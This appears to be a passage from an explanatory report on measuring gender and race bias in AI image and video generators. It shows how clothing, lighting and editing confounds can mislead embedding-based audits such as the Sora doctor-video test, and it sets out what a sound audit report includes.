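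That seems to contradict Hirota and colleagues, who found that lighting hardly mattered. But they shifted brightness only slightly, while the synthetic faces had flat, natural or unusual lighting. The two studies also used different scores. Lighting tended to raise or lower a face's similarity to positive and negative words together, so much of its effect would cancel in a score that subtracts one similarity from another, as the embedding test for the Sora videos does.

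The largest differences were between individual faces within the same group, so an auditor who compares one man with one woman could easily mistake a difference between two faces for a difference between genders. Hausladen and colleagues avoided this by using a set, built by other researchers, that has a version of each of 100 starting faces for every group.

They also repeated the analysis on two collections of real photographs, where expression, pose and lighting varied freely, and found much less distinct differences between groups. The uncontrolled variation may have hidden these differences, much as busy backgrounds may have hidden part of the bias in Hirota and colleagues' photographs.

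### When the editor has stereotypes of its own

Hirota and colleagues avoided AI editing because the editing model might add its own biases, and more recent evidence shows that this is a real risk.

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three open image editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, half of them about jobs. One instruction was to depict the person as a cleaner or janitor with a practical, work-ready appearance. None asked for a change of race, gender or skin tone. According to two vision-language models, 62% to 71% of the results had lighter skin than the original, depending on the editor. Skin became lighter in 72% to 75% of the edits of Indian and Black people and 44% of those of White people. The perceived race changed in 14% of the edits of Indian people and 1% of those of White people.

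Human annotators saw less lightening than the models did. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin, the annotators gave the three editors average scores of about 3.2, while the models gave averages of about 3.5 to 3.6 on the same images. The annotators did confirm that the change differed between racial groups, so the problem is real even if the percentages are too high.

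An auditor who dresses people as janitors in this way could be comparing images that differ in both outfit and skin tone. Naming a garment is safer than naming a job but may not be enough. Seo and colleagues also added a description of the person's visible features to the instruction for the editor that had changed race the most. On a five-point scale of perceived racial change, this reduced the average score by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for White people, who had changed very little to begin with.

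*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that editing models made more unrequested changes to images of men, especially dark-skinned men, although most models made the requested changes about equally well for everyone. If the same clothing swap alters men's faces more than women's, the scores for men may move further for that reason alone.

The coat-for-coat control, which replaces a white coat with another white coat, is worth running on men and women separately because the editor can change their scores by different amounts. Suppose replacing a white coat with scrubs lowers the average score by 0.030 for men and 0.020 for women, while replacing it with another white coat lowers the score by 0.012 for men and 0.002 for women. Subtracting the control leaves a drop of 0.018 for both groups, so the clothing has the same effect on each and the editor accounts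 for the larger drop among men.

Where possible, the auditor should also paste the original face and hair back into the edited picture and check the neckline for visible joins. This removes most accidental changes to the person, although the edit may still have changed their build or posture.

### Editing the doctor videos

Most of the procedure used on photographs also works on generated images and video, but the percentages measured on photographs don't carry over. Sun and colleagues' Sora videos already had plain grey backgrounds, so blurring them would change little, and clothing is the obvious cue to edit. If removing a doctor's coat moved the score a lot, that would show that CLIP gives the coat a lot of weight, but not how often Sora depicts a doctor as a woman.

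The table shows invented results for the 30 doctor videos, with the reference videos of men and women unchanged. The auditor has to apply each edit to every frame and make the mask follow the person.

| Edit to the doctor videos | *d* | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | |
| Grey patch over the clothes | 0.86 | +0.90 |
| Grey patch of the same size on the background | 0.26 | +0.30 |
| White coat replaced with a plain T-shirt | 0.71 | +0.75 |
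| White coat replaced with another white coat | 0.06 | +0.10 |

Covering the clothes moves the effect size by 0.90, but a patch that covers nothing important moves it by 0.30, so about 0.60 comes from hiding the clothes. The same subtraction for the swap gives 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. Because the two edits have different side effects, their agreement makes the coat a much more convincing explanation than either result alone. The figures needn't match exactly, because the patch hides the clothing while the swap replaces one garment with another.

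Percentages would be useless here because they depend on the starting score. A change from −0.04 to 0.71 is a sensitivity of almost 1,900%, but an equal change from 0.50 would be 150%. Reporting the average score before dividing by the standard deviation also helps, since an edit that makes the videos look more alike can raise *d* without moving the average. Because each video serves as its own comparison, the auditor can calculate the change for each of the 30 and see whether most moved in the same direction or a few unusual ones produced the result.

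The auditor could instead edit the reference videos to test whether the clothes in them are causing the problem. They could put every reference man and woman in the same grey T-shirt and check whether the unedited doctors then score clearly on the men's side.

Neither result replaces the original score. If the generator dresses male and female doctors differently, giving them all the same clothes over-adjusts the score by removing part of the bias. If an auditor publishes the scores before and after the edit, along with the control, readers can see how much of the association depends on the clothes.

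## Drawing and reporting conclusions from an audit

People mostly use bias audits to compare generators, to check whether a fix worked, or to claim that a generator matches the real workforce. An uncontrolled cue can lead to the wrong conclusion in all three cases, even if every calculation is correct.

### Comparing generators

Suppose two video generators each make 30 videos of doctors, 28 of men and 2 of women. One shows its doctors in white coats and the other shows them in ordinary clothes. In the invented model of the Sora result, where the coats lower every score by 0.0267, the first generator gets an effect size of −0.04 and the second gets 1.44. A buyer who saw only these scores would choose the first as unbiased, although both generators show the same number of women.

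A confidence interval wouldn't show the buyer that the coats caused the difference in scores. The gap between the two effect sizes is 1.48, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.1, so it is far too large to be due to chance. Making more videos would only narrow the interval around a misleading number.

The counts would reveal the problem immediately, since they are the same for both generators. So would scores against matched references.

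An auditor comparing generators also has to decide where the reference videos come from. If each generator supplies its own reference videos of men and women, a gap between the generators may come from the references. For example, one generator might put ordinary women in pale tops while the other puts them in dark ones. If both generators share one set of references, the lighting and colours typical of one generator may happen to resemble those in the men's reference videos. Scoring the doctors both ways is worthwhile, because a gap that appears with only one choice of references is weak evidence about gender.

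If two generators have the same average score measured against the same references, the one whose videos are more alike will have a larger effect size, so the auditor should compare average scores as well as effect sizes.

### Checking a fix

To try to reduce Sora's bias, Sun and colleagues added a sentence to every job and award prompt asking for unbiased output. They tried two versions of the sentence, identical except that one used the word "response" and the other "output".

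For jobs associated with men or White people, the scores fell to between −0.2 and 0.2, which Sun and colleagues treat as neutral. But the scores for nurses and elementary school teachers, which already leaned toward women, moved further in that direction. The scores for janitors, postal workers and security guards shifted from leaning toward European Americans to leaning toward African Americans.

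Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about how many of the five Black-associated jobs became more associated with Black people. In the abstract, they report two, janitor and postal worker, but in the discussion they write that all five did. The proceedings version has the same discrepancy.

Different meanings of "worse" might explain it. All five jobs started closer to European Americans, so a shift towards African Americans first brings the score nearer to zero. A change from 0.27 to −0.20 is a shift towards Black people, but it leaves the association slightly weaker. The shift looks worse if the benchmark is the workforce, because postal workers, for example, are 62.1% White and 20.4% Black.

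The claim that the added sentence reduced the size of the effects has a similar problem. For the Nobel Peace Prize, the gender score went from −0.10 to −0.23 with one version and −0.26 with the other, so the association with women grew. But with 30 videos in each set, the margin of error for such a change is about 0.5, so this one could easily be chance.

The scores for all 24 jobs and awards shifted towards women and Black people, which is better evidence that the sentence had an effect. Either Sora drew more women and Black people, or it dressed or lit people differently.

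The invented model shows why the effect size can't distinguish between these explanations. In this model, a White person raises the score by 0.03 and a Black person lowers it by 0.03. The matched references are White and Black postal workers whose prompts include the same added sentence.

| Postal worker videos | White and Black people | Shift from clothes or lighting | *d*, general references | *d*, matched references |
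|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 19 and 11 | none | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| After, if the people changed | 11 and 19 | none | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| After, if only their appearance changed | 19 and 11 | −0.016 | −0.26 | 0.26 |

With the general references, the two possible results of the fix look identical. Counting the people in the videos would distinguish them, but Sun and colleagues don't give counts before and after the fix. The 2,160 videos for the jobs and awards, with and without the two sentences, are few enough to label by hand. It would also help to add the sentence to the prompts for "a man" and "a woman". If those videos also moved towards the women's side, the sentence must be changing more than who appears.

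Nurses are a particularly good test because nearly all of them may already be women. If Sora had already drawn 29 women and one man, the fix could replace only that man, which would lower the average score by 0.002 in the model. A larger drop would have to come from something else, such as hair or scrubs. The average is a better measure than *d* here, because replacing the last man also makes the videos more alike, which moves *d* from −1.9 to −3.0.

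In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested a similar fix on five image generators and did count the people. Their neutral prompts were phrases such as "A CEO in an office". The fairness prompts also asked for a single person, diversity "across the batch", no stereotypes and a realistic style. They made ten images per prompt, about 500 in all, and at least two people checked the labels for each image. The table shows the percentage of women with the neutral prompts and with the fairness prompts.

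| Generator | CEO | Nurse | Software engineer | Teacher | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70 → 100 | 30 → 29 | 60 → 100 | 70 → 60 | 90 → 71 |
| Imagen 4.0 | 50 → 90 | 100 → 40 | 0 → 90 | 100 → 100 | 40 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 43 | 90 → 100 | 40 → 22 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Grok-2 Image | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 10 |

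Grok-2 replaced all its male CEOs and software engineers with women but left the nurses and teachers entirely female. Imagen's nurses went from all female to mostly male. Excluding the few people whom the annotators placed in other categories, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses went from all White to all Black, and its teachers from all White to all Asian.

Some of these changes are too large to be chance, but ten images are too few to establish the smaller ones. A generator whose true rate of women was as high as 28% could produce none in ten images. If the fix had no effect on Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's images of software engineers, a difference as large as that between 0% and 30% would still occur about a fifth of the time. Figures such as 29% and 71% can't come from ten images, so some images must be missing from the counts.

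The wording of the fix may have caused some of the overcorrection. Raza and colleagues asked for diversity across a batch, but their example code requests one image at a time, so the generator has no batch to balance and may draw a woman every time. A fairer test would request all ten images together. The neutral prompts should also have asked for a single person and a realistic style, so that the prompts differed only in their words about diversity and stereotypes.

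Counting people avoids the main problem with the Sora test, but it leaves out how they look. A generator could replace its male CEOs with women and dress all the women as assistants, and the counts alone would make the fix seem successful. An auditor needs to count people and record their clothes, both before and after the fix.

### Matching the workforce

Sun and colleagues also compared Sora's scores with US employment figures. Across 17 jobs, the gender scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the percentage of men, and the race scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the percentage of White workers. The researchers conclude that Sora's bias largely reflects real demographic patterns.

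A correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, whatever the slope or height of the line, so it can be high even if a generator greatly exaggerates the differences between jobs. Men are the majority in 11 of the 17 jobs and the minority in the other 6. If a generator drew only men for those 11 jobs and only women for the other 6, its output would be as stereotyped as possible, but the correlation between its share of men and the real share would be 0.92.

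A high correlation can also coexist with a score near zero for doctors. Suppose the score for every job lies exactly on this invented line:

$$d=0.02\times(\text{percentage of men}-50)$$

Doctors are 63.3% men in the employment figures, so they would score 0.27. If we change only their score to −0.04, the figure from the Sora test, the correlation across all 17 jobs is still 0.99. If we change it to 1.44, the model's score for 28 men and 2 women, the correlation falls to 0.91.

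So the misleading score matches the workforce better than the accurate one. Sora draws a much higher share of male doctors than the profession has, which would put an accurate score far above the line. A high correlation with the workforce therefore can't show that clothing didn't affect the scores.

A confound that shifts every job's score by the same amount doesn't change the correlation, but it can change which side a job falls on. If clothing lowered all 17 scores on the invented line by 0.5, seven jobs, including doctor, lawyer and janitor, would switch from the men's side to the women's side.

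The correlations for awards are based on even less data. Across seven awards, Sun and colleagues report correlations of 0.88 for the share of male winners and 0.99 for the share of non-Black winners. In their figures, four of the awards have no Black winners, while the Nobel Peace Prize has 12 out of 111. That one prize accounts for more than three-quarters of the variation in the non-Black share, so the 0.99 mostly reflects a difference in scores between Sora's Peace Prize winners and its winners of the other awards.

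Someone who wants to know whether a generator matches the workforce should compare the shares for each job. For Sora's doctors, that comparison shows a large gap that is not apparent from the correlation of 0.93.

### What developers publish

Developers' own documents may contain better audits. The most detailed recent one is in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which compares GPT-4o's image generator with DALL·E 3. The prompts described people, such as "a doctor", without specifying gender or race. In pictures of individuals, GPT-4o showed men 79% of the time and White people 67% of the time, compared with 86% and 90% for DALL·E 3.

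OpenAI also reports an entropy score for gender, which is 0 if everyone is the same gender and 1 for an even split. A mix of 79% men and 21% women would score 0.74, but GPT-4o scored 0.27. If that figure is an average over prompts, as OpenAI's description suggests, most prompts still produced nearly all men or nearly all women.

OpenAI also measured the share of prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 tries, which rose from 35% for DALL·E 3 to 46% for GPT-4o. This measure is very sensitive to labelling mistakes, since one wrong label in 20 can make a prompt look diverse. If a generator drew only men and the labeller mistook 2% of them for women, 33% of prompts would appear to produce both genders. With a 3% error rate, the figure would be 46%.

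If the clothes or hairstyles in GPT-4o's images made people slightly harder to label, the score could rise even if the mix of people stayed the same. A one-point rise in the error rate couldn't explain the whole seven-point drop in the share of men, so there was probably some real improvement. But OpenAI doesn't give the labeller's error rate, the number of prompts or any confidence intervals, and it doesn't mention clothing or scenes in its bias results.

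Google's technical report on Veo 3, *Veo*, describes an audit of 140 professions with 16 videos each. Google labelled the videos by perceived skin tone, age and gender and found that Veo 3 leaned towards lighter skin when the prompt didn't specify race, but the report gives no figures. Sixteen videos are too few to conclude much about a single profession, because even if all 16 showed men, the true share of men could be as low as about 81%.

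In a smaller check, Google looked at whether similar scenes changed with the people in them and whether particular scenes had negative associations with particular people. It found that some terms were "spuriously correlated" with certain groups, but didn't name the terms or groups. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) repeats the findings about skin tone and terms, again without figures. Neither document mentions clothing.

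Five other documents from 2025 and 2026 contain no figures on the gender or race of the people depicted, and nothing on how clothing or scenes might affect a bias audit. Their published results cover other things:

- OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports how well safety filters worked. They blocked between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category.
- Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) gives human ratings of image quality and editing, with margins of error. It refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash for further safety details.
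- OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that 99.1% of the images from prompts designed to break the rules were either harmless or caught by the filters in standard mode.
- Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) has no test results for this video model. Google DeepMind plans to publish capability results when it offers the model to developers.
- OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 1.09% of deliberately difficult prompts led to an unsafe image that the filters missed for one model, and 1.41% for the other. It includes significance tests.

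Because of these omissions, a buyer can't use these cards to compare how the models depict women and men. The omissions don't show that the companies ran no bias tests, or that their generators are biased or unbiased.

### What to put in an audit report

Readers need enough detail to check whether a cue such as clothing could explain the result. A report should therefore state:

- **The quantity.** Say whether the audit measures who appears, how each group looks, what the whole picture resembles, or how a viewer responds to the person.
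- **The prompts.** Give the exact wording, any automatic rewriting, the version of the generator, and how many images the auditor discarded and why.
- **The reference sets.** Include the prompts and sample images, and say how often the men, the women and the target group wear coats, glasses and other common items.
- **The counts.** Put the number of people in each group next to every embedding score, along with the "cannot tell" cases and the labeller's error rate for each outfit.
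- **The calculation.** Give the formula for *d*, the average score and the standard deviation, so that readers can see which of them changed.
- **The sensitivity.** Show how far the score moves, and in which direction, when the clothing or background changes. Include the control edit.
- **The sample size and intervals.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 79% and 86% men, an auditor needs about 460 images from each generator.

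For an invented set of 400 doctor videos, the main result could read: "Annotators saw men in 92% of the videos (95% interval 89% to 94%). The effect size was −0.05 when the videos were compared with men and women in everyday clothes, and 1.3 when they were compared with male and female doctors. Swapping the white coats for T-shirts raised the first effect size by 0.7 more than the control edit did." These results show that most of the doctors are men and that the −0.05 is not evidence of balance.

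Many published audits leave out some of this information, but readers can still look for signs that a cue may be distorting a result. None of these signs is proof, because labelling errors or a small sample can produce some of the same patterns.

- The counts and the scores disagree, as they did for Sora's doctors.
- The score changes a lot when the auditor replaces the reference sets and leaves the target videos alone.
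- The target group wears uniforms or work clothes, and the people in the reference sets don't.
- After a change to the prompt, every score moves in the same direction, even for jobs where nearly everyone already belonged to the group that the scores moved towards.
- The gap between two generators is smaller than the change caused by a harmless edit, such as replacing one white coat with another.
- The auditor checked the scores against human labels only where the scores were significant, as in the Sora study.
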